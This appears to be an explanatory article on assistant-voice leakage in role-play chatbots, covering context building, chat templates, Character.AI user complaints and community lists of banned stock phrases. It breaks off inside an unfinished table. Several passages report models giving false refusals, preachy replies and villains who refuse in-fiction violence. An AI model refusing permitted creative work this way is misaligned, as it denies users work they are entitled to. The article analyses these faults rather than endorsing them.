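# Assistant-voice leakage in role-play and character chatbots: what users report and what it shows

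## How character chatbots work and what the assistant voice is

A character chatbot uses a large language model to write the lines of an invented or existing character while a user writes the other side. The model produces text by predicting what comes next. People use these programs for interactive stories, fan fiction and company. Developers first trained most of the underlying models to be helpful assistants, and role-players complain that the assistant voice keeps returning in the characters' lines.

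In an invented example of assistant-voice leakage, a user plays a traveller and the model plays Sir Hugh, a fourteenth-century knight. The traveller asks whether they should ford the river before dark. "In mail? We should be at the bottom by vespers," Sir Hugh answers. "There is a miller upstream who owes me straw and a fire." When the traveller asks again, Sir Hugh replies, "There are several factors to consider, good traveller. Crossing now could save time, but safety should come first. Would you like me to compare the options?" The model is still playing Sir Hugh, but the list of considerations, the safety advice and the offer to compare options are typical of an assistant. The third time the traveller asks, the model drops the character and begins, "As an AI, I can't assess real river conditions, but I'm happy to continue our story!"

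A chat model's default assistant persona is the helpful AI character it plays when nobody gives it another role. The assistant voice is the wording and manner typical of that persona: disclaimers, hedges, reminders, even-handed summaries and offers of help. Assistant-voice leakage is the appearance of this voice in text that a character is supposed to be speaking or narrating. Sir Hugh's second answer is a register leak, and his third is an identity break. Both look like persona regression, in which the model's behaviour moves from the assigned character back towards the assistant. It is hard to judge how strong this tendency is, or how many complaints have some other cause, without knowing where the knight's lines come from.

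### Hosted platforms and open front-ends

On a hosted platform, the company picks the model and sets the filters. The best known is Character.AI. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) cites a press figure of over 20 million monthly users in October 2024. A creator there supplies a name, a short description and a greeting, and may add a long description of up to 500 characters and a free-form definition of up to 32,000. Among the characters that Lee and Joseph collected between July 2024 and January 2025, 33% had a long description and 4% had a definition (their crawler read public pages, so the real shares may be higher). If a knight with only a name, a short description and a greeting soon sounds generic, the thin description is at least as plausible a cause as any pull towards the assistant voice.

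The creator's text is also only one influence on a reply. *Character Book*, an older Character.AI guide for creators, lists four: the attributes the creator wrote, training from conversations (star ratings, for example), the persona the user set up, and the current conversation. Ratings could therefore slowly change a character even if its creator edits nothing. Character.AI also changes the underlying model. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* records the company's shift in 2025 from its own Kaiju models towards open-source ones. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a later round of changes, in which the company replaced several models that users liked with a set called Pipsqueak 2 and added content filters.

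*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, describes the models behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight successive versions between August 2024 and April 2025, so a character could have run on eight different models in under a year without its creator changing anything.

Users of an open front-end make these choices themselves. SillyTavern, free software that began in February 2023 as an offshoot of TavernAI, is only an interface. People install it on their own machines and connect it to a model of their choice, either a company's paid service or a model that runs on their own graphics card. SillyTavern's *FAQ* calls the paid services black boxes, and their providers can still filter what passes through, but the user can read everything that the front-end sends. *Sukino's Findings*, a hobbyist's index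 of role-play resources, tells newcomers that characters behave the same in any front-end. That holds only if the front-ends send the same text, but it rightly emphasizes the model and the input.

Complaints from users of open front-ends are more useful for working out why a character broke character than complaints from users of hosted platforms. SillyTavern users can name the model and check its input, whereas Character.AI users often can't tell whether the cause was a new model, a new filter or a temporary problem.

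### How a front-end builds the character

The model keeps no Sir Hugh between messages. Each time the traveller speaks, the front-end gathers the relevant text and sends all of it again, and the model writes what comes next. That text is the context. The knight's part of it comes mainly from a character card, a file holding a character's description, opening message and example dialogue. By default, according to SillyTavern's *Context Template*, the system prompt (general instructions to the model) and the card's descriptive fields come first, then the example messages, then the chat so far. For Sir Hugh the whole would look roughly like this:

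| Part of the context | Sir Hugh's version | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to write Sir Hugh's next reply in a fictional chat with the traveller | Always |
| Card: description, personality, scenario | His age, temper and allegiance; the road to the river | Always |
| Card: example messages | A few short exchanges in his manner | Until the chat needs the room |
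| Chat history, starting with the card's opening message | Everything he and the traveller have said | The oldest messages drop out first |
| Final instructions, if the user has written any | A reminder to keep replies short | Always |
| Cue for the reply | A marker that opens the model's turn, often with his name after it | Always |

The right-hand column matters because every model can process only a limited amount of context, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). SillyTavern's *Character Design* gives the example of an early model with a limit of 2,048 tokens: a card of 1,000 tokens takes up nearly half, and at 200 to 300 tokens a reply, the rest holds about three exchanges. Current models have far more room, but a long enough story still outgrows it. The model then loses the example messages and the opening scene, which are the best samples of how Sir Hugh talks. If he becomes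 bland after several hours, the cause may be the lost examples rather than the assistant persona.

A heading in *Sukino's Guides and Tips for AI Roleplay* calls the character an illusion. SillyTavern has a button that displays the raw input behind any reply, which is one long block of text. The card, the lorebook (background notes that the software inserts when certain words come up) and the system prompt are separate boxes in the interface to help the user stay organized. The model receives the words in them and nothing else that defines the character.

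The first row of the table paraphrases SillyTavern's default instruction, which SillyTavern's *Prompts* gives in full. The instruction is to write the character's next reply in a fictional chat, so it leaves room for a writer separate from the knight. "I'm happy to continue our story!" breaks character if the knight says it, but it is an ordinary remark from a hired writer. Users can replace the instruction with one that addresses the model directly as the character, though either version is one passage among many in the context.

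The character exists only as words in the context, so some lines that sound like the assistant may come from the character card itself. SillyTavern's sample dialogue for Aqua, a pub-loving goddess, has her greet a newcomer with "Do you need any assistance?" A chatbot that offered help would be following that card correctly. Sukino similarly argues that cards pasted together from wiki entries produce detached replies because the entries describe the character in a detached tone.

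Each lapse into the assistant voice also makes further lapses more likely. SillyTavern's developers describe the message history as the model's style guide for word choice, so if the traveller leaves the help-desk answer about the ford in the chat, it becomes an example of how Sir Hugh speaks. Ten lapses in one long chat are therefore weaker evidence of a tendency toward the assistant voice than one lapse in each of ten new chats.

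### Base models, post-training and the assistant's turn

The model's training fills in whatever the context leaves open. Developers first train a network to continue text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. Given the first half of a chivalric romance, a base model writes more romance. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on one of the main post-training methods, quotes the developer Anthropic as saying that this stage turns its model "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant". A post-trained model that follows instructions in a chat format is called an instruct model. Hobbyists sometimes train either kind of model further on role-play and fiction, which produces a role-play fine-tune.

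The chat format introduces the assistant role into role-play. Hugging Face, whose site distributes many open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Software formats the conversation as one long text, with special markers showing who is speaking. The common roles are "system" for directives on how to act, "user" for the human and "assistant" for the model. The text usually ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

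Sir Hugh's lines go in the assistant's turn. When SillyTavern formats the prompt itself, its *Instruct Mode* settings put the assistant marker at the end of the input, and the user can have the character's name added after it. For services that accept only a list of messages, SillyTavern's *Prompt Manager* lets the user choose which of the three roles each instruction comes from, but the reply still arrives as the assistant's message.

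This suggests a mechanism for persona regression. During post-training, helpful and careful answers repeatedly followed the marker that starts the assistant's turn. In role-play, the same marker comes just before a knight's lines. The character card and chat history make knightly lines likely, but the marker makes assistant-like lines more likely than they would be in a plain story, by triggering a default that researchers have also traced in models' internal activations. The size of this effect has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the format alone.

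Role-players can avoid using the assistant's turn if they choose the right model. When SillyTavern's instruct mode is off, the software can end the input with the character's name and a colon, as in a play script, and a base model will complete the line. SillyTavern's developers note that NovelAI never trained its own models on instruct formatting, and that applying the format to the whole input makes their output worse. The wrong format harms other models too. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on Mistral-7B that expect different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Some complaints that a character has "gone wrong" will be the result of a user choosing the wrong template.

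Models that companies build for characters also have some assistant training in them. Nie and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and mixed the data from its original post-training into their own, partly to maintain its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Sukino tells newcomers that language models are "corporate-made work assistants and problem solvers first", which fairly describes the order in which most instruct models are developed.

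### Three complaints that users lump together

"It stopped sounding like my character" covers at least three different faults.

An identity break is leakage in which the model says it is an AI or speaks as the assistant instead of the character. It is the easiest fault to recognise and the hardest to attribute to another cause, but such a reply may be appropriate if the character is a robot or the user has stepped out of the story to ask a real question. A hosted platform may also block a reply, as Meta's system automatically does when one fails its safety checks, and any notice the platform shows instead is its own text, not the model's.

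In a register leak, the character keeps its name but talks like an assistant. Hugging Face's guide has a mild example, in which Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, is instructed to be a friendly chatbot that always responds like a pirate. When the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the reply begins, "Matey, I'm afraid I must inform ye that humans cannot eat helicopters," and goes on to explain what food is. The reply uses pirate words, but its phrasing sounds like customer service. The instructions did ask for a chatbot, though, so that phrasing arguably fits them. Identifying a register leak takes judgement because it depends on the character. Offering help is in character for a butler and hedging is in character for a diplomat, but Sir Hugh's first answer suggests that neither is in character for him.

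Stock prose, which users call "slop" or "GPT-isms", consists of the fiction clichés that models overuse whatever the character. For example, a model might have Sir Hugh refuse the ford in a voice "barely above a whisper", then use the same phrase for a detective and a dragon the next day. Users are right to find this annoying, but persona regression is movement towards the assistant, and the assistant doesn't use that phrase when it answers a question about train times. The phrase is a habit of the model's fiction writing and may have nothing to do with who is speaking. Identity breaks and register leaks are direct signs of regression because they show the assistant's own manner.

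Meta's records show that these faults can change separately. Nie and colleagues counted preachy tone, false refusals (turning down a harmless request) and templated responses (a pattern or phrase that recurs across replies) as separate failures. The phrases their models overused included "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", at rates of 4.14%, 3.3% and 3.2%, which sound more like an excitable friend than a cautious assistant. Over 15 versions, preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%, while emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12 before the team reduced it. The comparison is rough, since another language model scored preachiness and some characters are supposed to preach. Still, a single drift towards the assistant voice probably doesn't explain both trends.

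The same paper describes how such habits can arise when training relies partly on choices between two replies. If the preferred replies happen to contain a certain phrase or more emoji, further training can make that feature more common everywhere, whether or not it was why they were preferred. The team therefore watched for features as small as the words "I feel like". So post-training can produce stock phrasing as well as the assistant persona, including phrases that the base model never overused.

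Stock prose and the assistant voice overlap somewhat. Nie and colleagues list "templated refusal" among the overused phrases, next to "OMG", and a refusal in fixed wording is both a verbal tic and an instance of the assistant voice. Stock prose could also be an indirect sign of regression, if a model used more of it as the character's manner faded and the assistant's hedges and offers of help appeared. Showing this would require counting clichés and assistant phrases separately in the same chats, with several different characters.

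## What users of character platforms report

In published accounts, users of character platforms mostly complain that their characters have become bland or all alike, and they often say the change began in a particular week. They seldom complain that a character announced it was an AI. Assistant-voice leakage would make characters bland and alike, but so would a new model, a stricter filter or a shorter memory.

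### Character.AI in June 2024

In June 2024, Character.AI users reported on Reddit that their bots' personalities had suddenly changed, and 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’* collected several of their accounts. One woman who liked talking to Astarion, a character from the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate*, used to choose between several versions of him with distinct personalities. Around 22 June they became "interchangeable". They kept asking "can I ask you a question" or announcing actions they never took, and they seemed to remember only the last message or two. Another user's bot, which played the *Street Fighter* character Juri Han, would no longer fight. This user blamed the filter, and was also tired of every bot "smirking", "feigning" and feeling "a pang of" something.

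These are different faults. A fighter who won't fight has become milder, which might be due to the assistant persona, but a filter on violence would have the same effect. The smirking is stock prose, and the loops and poor memory suggest a problem with the model or its context.

The timing also suggests that persona regression isn't the whole explanation. The woman with the Astarions said that some of the best performance she had seen on the site came in the weeks just before the change. The effects of post-training don't wear off and come back like that, so something else had probably changed.

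Character.AI told 404 Media that it had made no "major changes", but that some users might have been part of a test of small feature tweaks. If so, two people talking to the same character on the same day could have reached opposite conclusions about it. The company's move to open-source models can't explain what users reported, because it came later. Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control* places the move after August 2024, when Google hired both founders.

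### Pipsqueak 2, Yap and Rawr

The complaints of 2026 have a clearer trigger. On 28 April, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026), Character.AI announced that its Pipsqueak 2 model offered stronger character consistency and better memory. The company made it the default for free accounts, moved existing chats to the new style, and retired some older chat styles at once and others around 8 May. Characters kept their descriptions and chat histories, but a different model now generated their replies. The effect of the new model is hard to isolate because 404 Media reports new filters and tighter usage limits from the same period.

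Users hated Character.AI's Pipsqueak 2 model. One critical Reddit post drew over a thousand upvotes. People said that the model repeated itself, piled up dramatic description and paraphrased what they had just written. Regenerating a reply produced nearly the same one. They also said that characters delivered internal monologues, hardly spoke, and forced affection into plots where it didn't fit. One user told 404 Media that the model felt "lobotomized" and generic. Character.AI's staff opened a feedback thread, and its 1,000 comments were almost entirely negative. The top comment called the model "way over dramatic".

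Of these complaints, "generic" could describe an assistant, and the paraphrasing may fit too, because assistants tend to restate a question before they answer it. The other complaints describe characters that have moved away from the assistant voice. These characters are silent, romantic or melodramatic, while an assistant talks too much and avoids romance and melodrama.

By mid-May the company had released an experimental variant, Pipsqueak 2 Yap, with more dialogue and lighter narration. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users found the bots more engaging and less flowery, but some still found the writing bland and the romance forced. The lack of dialogue and the blandness were evidently separate problems, since the company could add dialogue without eliminating the blandness.

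*Character AI Rawr Sounds Like ChatGPT and the Fix Is Limited*, a RoboRhythms blog post, describes a 241-comment thread about Rawr, the model that replaced Yap in late May. Users in the thread say that characters who once had a voice now sound like a generic assistant. This is the complaint closest to persona regression, but the source is poor. The post recommends rival apps to dissatisfied readers. It blames a "lighter inference architecture" and repeated safety filtering without evidence, and it doesn't make clear where its memory scores come from. It also contradicts itself, warning that users can't switch off a mode called Soft Launch but stating elsewhere that the company shut Soft Launch down on 8 May. The post lists the "can I ask you a question" loop among Rawr's most visible symptoms, although users were describing the same loop two years earlier.

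Even if RoboRhythms describes the thread accurately, "sounds like ChatGPT" could refer either to ChatGPT's assistant voice or to its fiction style, which many role-players recognise and dislike. The same post includes complaints about purple prose and characters who tilt their heads and smile softly, which suggests that at least some of these users meant the fiction style.

Character.AI had strong reasons to change its product that were unrelated to how characters sound. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) notes several lawsuits by families who said their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, which gave the company a reason to add filters. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company made its product worse and still spent a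 great deal of cash. This gave it a reason to run cheaper models, but doesn't prove that Pipsqueak 2 is one. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward.

### How many posts are about leakage

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analyzes 3,292 Reddit posts, dated between 2017 and August 2025, in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. The researchers selected these from 1.38 million posts and used software to sort them into topics. They then read a sample from each topic, named the topics and grouped related ones. One group, "risky and undesired bot behavior", contains 665 of the 3,292 posts, or 20.2%.

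It would be wrong to say that a fifth of these users complained of leakage. The group has four topics:

| Topic | Posts | Share of the 665 |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent and disturbing behaviour | 185 | 28% |
| Unwanted or unexpected behaviour in intimate relationships | 181 | 27% |
| Bots treated as people, and worries about this | 154 | 23% |
| Prompting strategies and unwanted output | 145 | 22% |

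Chang and colleagues did not count assistant-voice leakage separately. It would most likely appear in one topic, a group of 185 posts. The sample post for that topic describes a companion who used to be "lovely and creative" and now has almost no personality. But the researchers' description of the topic also includes nonsense replies, invented backstories, forgotten names and companions who became anxious or ashamed, none of which sounds much like an assistant. All 185 posts came from three forums about Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion, so they are not evidence about Character.AI.

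The 181 posts on intimacy lean toward unprompted escalation, which is roughly the opposite of leakage. The researchers write that "many" users reported advances or sudden escalation they hadn't asked for, while "some" reported a companion who had cooled. If every post in the first topic were about leakage and every post in the second about escalation, the two would be about equal, each under 6% of the full sample. The real numbers could be lower, but they could also be higher because the software gave each post only one topic. Some complaints about characters losing their personality will have gone under filters (169 posts) or updates (133 posts), which the researchers put in a different group.

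The same study found that the odds of a post being in the undesired-behaviour group fell by 41% each year, while the odds for posts about platform rules and moderation rose by 36%. Companions may have started to behave better, or users may have met the same behaviour and begun to blame the company for it.

### Too tame and too forward

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read 2,078 posts from seven subreddits used by Character.AI users. By contrast, they found far more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much. The two studies don't really conflict, because half of Chang and colleagues' romance sample came from a single Replika forum, whereas Character.AI forbids pornographic content and filters for it. Chang and colleagues also classified complaints about filters under platform rules, so they didn't count many of the "too tame" posts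 as complaints about behaviour.

In the subreddits Kieserman and colleagues studied, users reported that the filter could stop a reply halfway through, and many believed it had made the characters duller in general. One user said a favourite character had been "adventurous and magical" but was now passive, forgetful and lacking in initiative. The passivity may be a register leak and the forgetfulness is a memory fault, and the user may have been wrong about the cause of both.

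Younger users have the same mixture of complaints. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied Character.AI's official Discord server. They used 4,172 self-introductions to learn who was there (half gave their age as 13 to 17) and 148 posts by under-18s to learn what they did and what annoyed them. One young user complained that villain bots "suddenly have morals and say 'I don't murder people'". This is the best candidate for a register leak among the complaints in these studies, because the bot is still nominally speaking as the villain but now has an assistant's scruples.

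Other users in the same sample described characters who started unwanted romances, and a 13-year-old complained in capitals that characters kept getting jealous despite their descriptions. The filter flagged scenes as mild as a dragon attacking a village. One user had written a character in a wheelchair, but the bot still described the character walking. A single tendency towards sounding like a polite, careful assistant might explain the squeamish villain, but it can't explain the jealousy or the wheelchair error.

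Users' explanations do little to establish the cause. In Kieserman and colleagues' sample, some blamed the developers, some blamed the character's creator, and some blamed other users for teaching the bots bad habits. Some people in Chang and colleagues' study suspected that human moderators were influencing replies in real time. Some creators warn in their characters' greetings that they don't fully control what the character will say. A newcomer could easily mistake these creator-written disclaimers for the assistant voice.

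### Flat dialogue without a long chat

A study of the farming game *Stardew Valley* avoids some of these complications. For *Democratizing Game Modding with GenAI* (2025), Zand Miralvand, Ronagh Nikghalb and colleagues built a tool that turns a short description into a new villager with a daily routine, tastes in gifts and lines of dialogue. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the text. Ten players tried the tool in a 70- to 90-minute session, used it on their own for six to 15 days, and then gave an interview of about an hour.

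One player wanted to recreate her late father, a teacher who loved his job but was tongue-in-cheek about it. She made three versions and wasn't completely happy with any of them, because the AI "just didn't understand that sort of sense of humor". The researchers had a similar problem in their own trials. One of their characters, Niklas, was a quiet young man who tinkers with computers and loves motorcycles. The tool gave him the line "Lovely afternoon, isn't it?", which they judged generic.

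The model wrote these lines from a fresh description, so they can't be the result of a long chat outgrowing its context. A character platform's filter can't have caused them either. The assistant persona remains a plausible cause, and the set-up may have encouraged it, since the tool's standing instruction begins by describing the model as "an assistant" helping to create a game mod. But the researchers also tuned their prompts to match the tone of the game, and a remark about the lovely afternoon suits a farming village well enough.

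Other players were pleased. One gave a few basic details about Dracula and got a Dracula he recognised, and another called most of his villager's dialogue "brilliant". Missing information may explain the difference. The model's training data included a great deal about Dracula but nothing about this particular teacher, so it had only his daughter's few sentences to work from, and a sense of humour is hard to convey in so little text. If that was the main difficulty, the model would fill the gaps with average, pleasant traits, and the character would be hard to tell apart from an assistant.

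### Why complaints give no rate

These reports don't show how often leakage happens, because nobody counted the ordinary replies. In June 2024 Character.AI said it served about 20,000 queries a second. If each query produces one reply, that is about 1.7 billion replies a day. A feedback thread with 1,000 comments could appear whether the fault affects one reply in ten or one in a million. Kieserman and colleagues deliberately didn't count complaints, because they wanted to know the range of users' experiences, not how common each one was.

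The people who post are also unusual. In the romance study, 91% of posters appear only once, and a person who writes a single post about a chatbot has probably had a striking experience with it. Blake and colleagues drew partly on channels for feedback and feature requests, which invite complaints. 404 Media lists five subreddits devoted to resisting Character.AI's changes or finding alternatives to it. App reviews provide larger samples, but reviewers also choose to post. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) used a language model to sort 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps by topic, and found that balancing content moderation against creative freedom was one of three main challenges. Topics as broad as "AI Performance" can't separate complaints about a character who talks like an assistant from complaints about a bad app.

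People notice when a character gets worse, so complaints surge after product changes. A burst of complaints in one week is good evidence that the product changed that week, but weak evidence about whether the assistant persona affects characters all the time. If the persona had been flattening every character on a platform since launch, users would have nothing to compare them with and might say very little, so a quiet forum is weak evidence that there is no constant effect.

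### Sorting the complaints by cause

The table lists each likely cause with a complaint that fits it and an observation that would support the diagnosis. Most of the complaints would also fit at least one other cause in the table.

| Likely cause | A complaint that fits | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona regression | Villains who suddenly have morals | Very different characters all become careful and obliging, in new chats, on a known model with no filter |
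| Platform filter | A reply that stops halfway; a warning after a punch | The notice has the same wording for every character, and a milder scene goes through |
| Text added by the provider or creator | A disclaimer in a greeting | The words, or an instruction to produce them, appear in the model's input or on the character's page |
| Changed model | Several Astarions who became interchangeable in the same week | Many characters change at once, and the old model still plays them properly |
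| Lost memory | A character who forgets names and fades as the story goes on | The fault is absent early in the chat and goes away when the user restates the facts |
| A small model's limits | A character in a wheelchair who walks | A larger model gets it right from the same input |

Take the villain who says "I don't murder people". The complaint came without a transcript, so every row is still open.

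The model probably wrote this line, because it is in the first person and a filter's notice would be written on the platform's behalf. A filter could still be involved if the platform discards a more violent reply and shows a milder one. The user can learn more by giving the villain a chance to do something wicked but harmless, such as cheating at cards. If he cheats with relish but refuses to murder, the restriction is on violence and his manner is intact. That restriction could come from a filter, or from post-training that makes the model refuse whichever character it is playing. If he apologises for cheating and suggests a fairer game, he has taken on the assistant's manner as well.

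When a villain acts kindly, the character's description may explain why. One popular Character.AI character in Kieserman and colleagues' sample is described as harsh "but is much nicer to you", and a villain with a line like that in his description is following it when he is kind. If the description calls only for cruelty, a new chat can show whether lost context is the cause. When a villain is ruthless for 80 messages and then softens, the early scenes that established him may no longer be in the model's context, and a reminder should restore the character. If he shows scruples in his second reply, lost context is not the cause.

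Checking whether the model changed is harder, because the user would need to run the same chat on the old model, and Character.AI has retired most of its old models. PiunikaWeb reports that Character.AI brought one of them, Soft Launch, back for a while, but only for paying subscribers. A user without access to the old model can ask whether other users' villains also turned good that week. Hidden instructions are even harder to rule out on a hosted platform. Someone running an open model on their own computer can check the input for hidden instructions and run the villain with no outside filter. They can also try the same character card on a larger model. If the villain stays evil there, and the smaller model also loses track of who is in the room, the smaller model's limited ability is probably the cause.

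If the villain still has scruples in a new chat, on a known model, with a wicked description and nothing hidden in the input, persona regression is the best explanation. One villain isn't enough to show how the model changes its characters in general, so the user would need to try quite different characters on the same model, such as a curt sergeant and a gushing innkeeper. If the sergeant starts offering options and the innkeeper becomes measured and even-handed, the characters are all moving towards the assistant. If all three start to smirk and fall in love with the traveller, the model has a strong default, but the default is a type of fictional character rather than the assistant.

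## Community lists of stock phrases and counts that test them

Role-players keep lists of words and phrases that their models use too often, such as descriptions of smirks, mostly so that software can block them. Unlike most forum complaints, the lists preserve exact wording, so anyone can check which entries an assistant would say.

### How a list grows

A list of stock phrases usually starts with one person who is annoyed by them. Sukino tells readers to add a phrase whenever the model writes something they don't like. Sukino came across the method in October 2024, when KoboldCPP, a free program for running models at home, introduced string bans. With a string ban, when a listed word or phrase appears in the output, the program backs up to just before it and has the model continue some other way.

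Sukino writes the entries to suit this tool. The entry "steeling h" catches both "steeling herself" and "steeling himself". Banning only "shiver" works badly because the model has already written "and sent", so it continues with a jolt or a shudder. Sukino therefore bans "sent shive", which removes the verb as well. A few entries are banned for reasons other than cliché. Sukino doesn't much mind "with the hem of" but bans it because the model uses it to put characters in shirts and skirts that nobody described.

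Other people keep lists for other purposes. TheDrummer, a hobbyist who makes role-play fine-tunes, used one to find clichés in training data. Novelcrafter's *What are AI-isms?* (2025) shows novelists how to enter words such as "palpable" and "tangible" in the company's writing software, which then highlights them in a draft. *LustyLis's QoL Garbage for SillyTavern*, last updated in January 2025, explains how to replace "solace" with a random synonym and shorten "a mixture of empathy and regret" to "empathy".

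A user of Sudowrite, another program for fiction writers, asked the company for a *Banned phrase list* because a stock genre phrase is great the first time but loses its value when it turns up twice in a chapter. Most entries on these lists are similarly harmless once and tiresome when repeated. Assistant phrases are different because a single use breaks character, as it would if Sir Hugh said "as an AI."

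No one edits the community's lists and advice centrally. Sukino describes role-play advice as scattered across Reddit threads, Discord chats and notes on Rentry, a site for posting plain pages. Users share lists with each other, often without a date or a record of which model produced which phrase.

### Counting one list

Sukino's published ban list has 364 entries. The table sorts them into three categories based only on their wording. An entry is an identity break if it presents the speaker as an AI, and a register leak if it is a disclaimer, hedge, reminder or offer of help in an assistant's usual phrasing. All other entries are classed as stock prose.

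| Class | Entries | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity break | 1 | 0.3% | "as an ai" |
| Register leak | 4 | 1.1% | "a reminder", "important to remember that", "however, it is important", "however, it's important" |
| Stock prose | 359 | 98.6% | "barely above a whisper", "dust motes danc", "maybe, just maybe" |

Some of these classifications are debatable. "A reminder" could come from an assistant's "a reminder that", but a novelist might also write that a scar was a reminder of the war. Six entries classed as stock prose could also be assistant phrases. "Choice is yours", "the ball is in your court", "what do you say" and "are you ready to navigate the" all hand the turn back to the user, as assistants often do. "Journey of mutual understanding" sounds like a mediator, and "for the sake of keeping things" probably continued with "appropriate" or a similar word. Adding all six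 brings the assistant's share to 11 entries, or 3%.

Repetition also inflates the denominator. Eighty entries are about eyes that gleam, glint, glow, shine, sparkle or twinkle, or are alight or full. Sukino combined five openings ("her", "his", "their", a comma, and a possessive such as "Hugh's") with "eye" or "eyes" and eight endings. If those 80 count as one, the list has 285 entries and the five assistant phrases make up 1.8% of it. By either count, the list consists overwhelmingly of fiction clichés.

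A ban on the list's 364 strings would have caught Sir Hugh's third answer at the ford, which began "As an AI". It would have missed his second answer, which mentioned several factors to consider and offered to compare the options, because that answer contains none of the strings. It would also have missed the villain's statement that he doesn't murder people.

### What recurs and what changes

TheDrummer cleaned roughly 80% of a role-play dataset before training *UnslopNemo v1 (Experiment)* on it, and listed the phrases to remove on the model's information page. The page is undated, but "Nemo" refers to a Mistral model from 2024. The list has 66 lines, including one duplicate, and none is an assistant phrase under the strict rule.

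Of its 65 distinct entries, 22 appear word for word in Sukino's list, and about a dozen more are the same phrases starting or ending at a different word. Two people annoyed by similar models would both write down "barely above a whisper", but they would be less likely to both choose the fragments "rivulets of" and "warring with". Some entries were therefore probably copied from one list to the other, or into both from a third. This makes the overlap weaker evidence than agreement between two independently compiled lists.

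A later list comes from a SillyTavern setup that biguswigus posted in March 2026 and revised in April. The setup is for larger models such as DeepSeek and GLM. In a second pass, a model rewrites each reply to remove 68 banned words and a longer set of phrases and patterns.

| Cliché | Sukino | TheDrummer | biguswigus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testaments | "testament to" | "testament" | "testament" |
| White knuckles | "knuckles whitening" | "knuckles turning white" | "knuckles whitening" |
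| Low voices | "voice a low purr" | "voice low" | "voice a low" |
| Words that hang | "words hung in the air" | none | "hung in the air" |
| Shivers | 13 strings | "shiver down", "shiver up" | none |
| Mischief | "mischie" | "mischief", "mischievous" | none |
| Hospitals and machines | none | none | "clinical", "antiseptic", "mechanical" |
| "It's not X, it's Y" | none | none | listed as a pattern |

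Stock phrases about knuckles and testaments persisted across a change of model families, while those about shivers and mischief seem to have given way to ozone, linoleum, static and "surgical precision". Three lists can't establish that the models' style shifted from romance to science fiction, partly because each list depends on what its keeper likes to play. The 2026 list bans "hooves clicking" and "tail swishing", which presumably reflect biguswigus's characters more than DeepSeek's habits. It also bans "years", "low" and "couldn't", which suggests that biguswigus has a very low tolerance for repetition.

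At least two phrases on the 2026 list also appear in earlier research. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found "unspoken" in about 15% of the responses it examined, and "hung in the air" in the writing of all three models it tested.

Lists made from other kinds of writing look different. *Overused Chat GPT Words & Phrases* (chrisgherbert, 2024), a list of general ChatGPT vocabulary from April 2024, includes "camaraderie" and "a testament to", but also "certainly", "firstly" and "furthermore", which are typical of an assistant explaining something. Role-players mostly left such words off their own lists, though they could have added them.

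This is some evidence that assistant-style wording such as "furthermore" is a less common nuisance than stock fiction phrases such as twinkling eyes, at least for people who keep ban lists. To use a string ban, these people generally have to run a model themselves, so they can choose one trained for role-play and may switch if it keeps calling itself an AI. Their lists are therefore a poor guide to what Character.AI users put up with.

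### Why a long list doesn't mean a frequent fault

The number of entries for a stock phrase depends largely on grammar and doesn't measure how often a model produces it. The list has 80 strings for twinkling eyes because English has many ways to say whose eyes they are, while the single string "As an ai" covers many identity breaks because they often open with those three words.

Sukino adds a phrase to the list after finding it annoying, but doesn't record how often it appeared or how much text did not contain it. When the model is replaced, entries that are no longer needed stay on the list, where they do no visible harm.

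Some bans also block harmless text without the user seeing it. A string ban matches letters inside longer words, and Sukino warns that banning "led with" would also block "filled with". Similarly, banning "as an ai" would block "as an aide to the king". String bans suit fixed phrases that rarely appear in harmless text, and only a small part of the assistant voice consists of such phrases.

Moralising has no fixed wording. A character can lecture the traveller about honesty in fourteenth-century English, and a list could block the lecture only by including all of it. Sukino's list includes a few phrases typical of forced optimism, such as "they would face it together", "renewed sense of purpose" and "face whatever challenges", but the model can still reconcile everybody by the end of the scene without them. A ban on fixed strings also misses "It's not X, it's Y", because X and Y change every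 time. biguswigus can list it only because a model does the checking and can recognise the pattern.

For the same reason, biguswigus handles the assistant voice outside the word list. One part of the setup tries to steer the model away from an "agentic/assistant role", and another corrects any character who is warmer, more formal or "more helpful" than the card allows. This user clearly knows the problem, yet the list bans almost no assistant phrases. A ban list with few assistant phrases is therefore weak evidence that characters rarely sound like assistants.

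### The over-representation ratio

Counting is the obvious remedy for a list's lack of numbers. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit, and compared the results with human text. For any word or phrase p, they divided its frequency in the model's writing by its frequency in the human writing:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

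A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the phrase as often as people do. For phrases, they first removed small words such as "against" and "her", so "heart hammered ribs" stands for any sentence in which a heart hammered against somebody's ribs. For Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, these are the four highest figures they give for single words, followed by the four highest for three-word phrases:

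| Word or phrase | Times the human rate |
|---|---|
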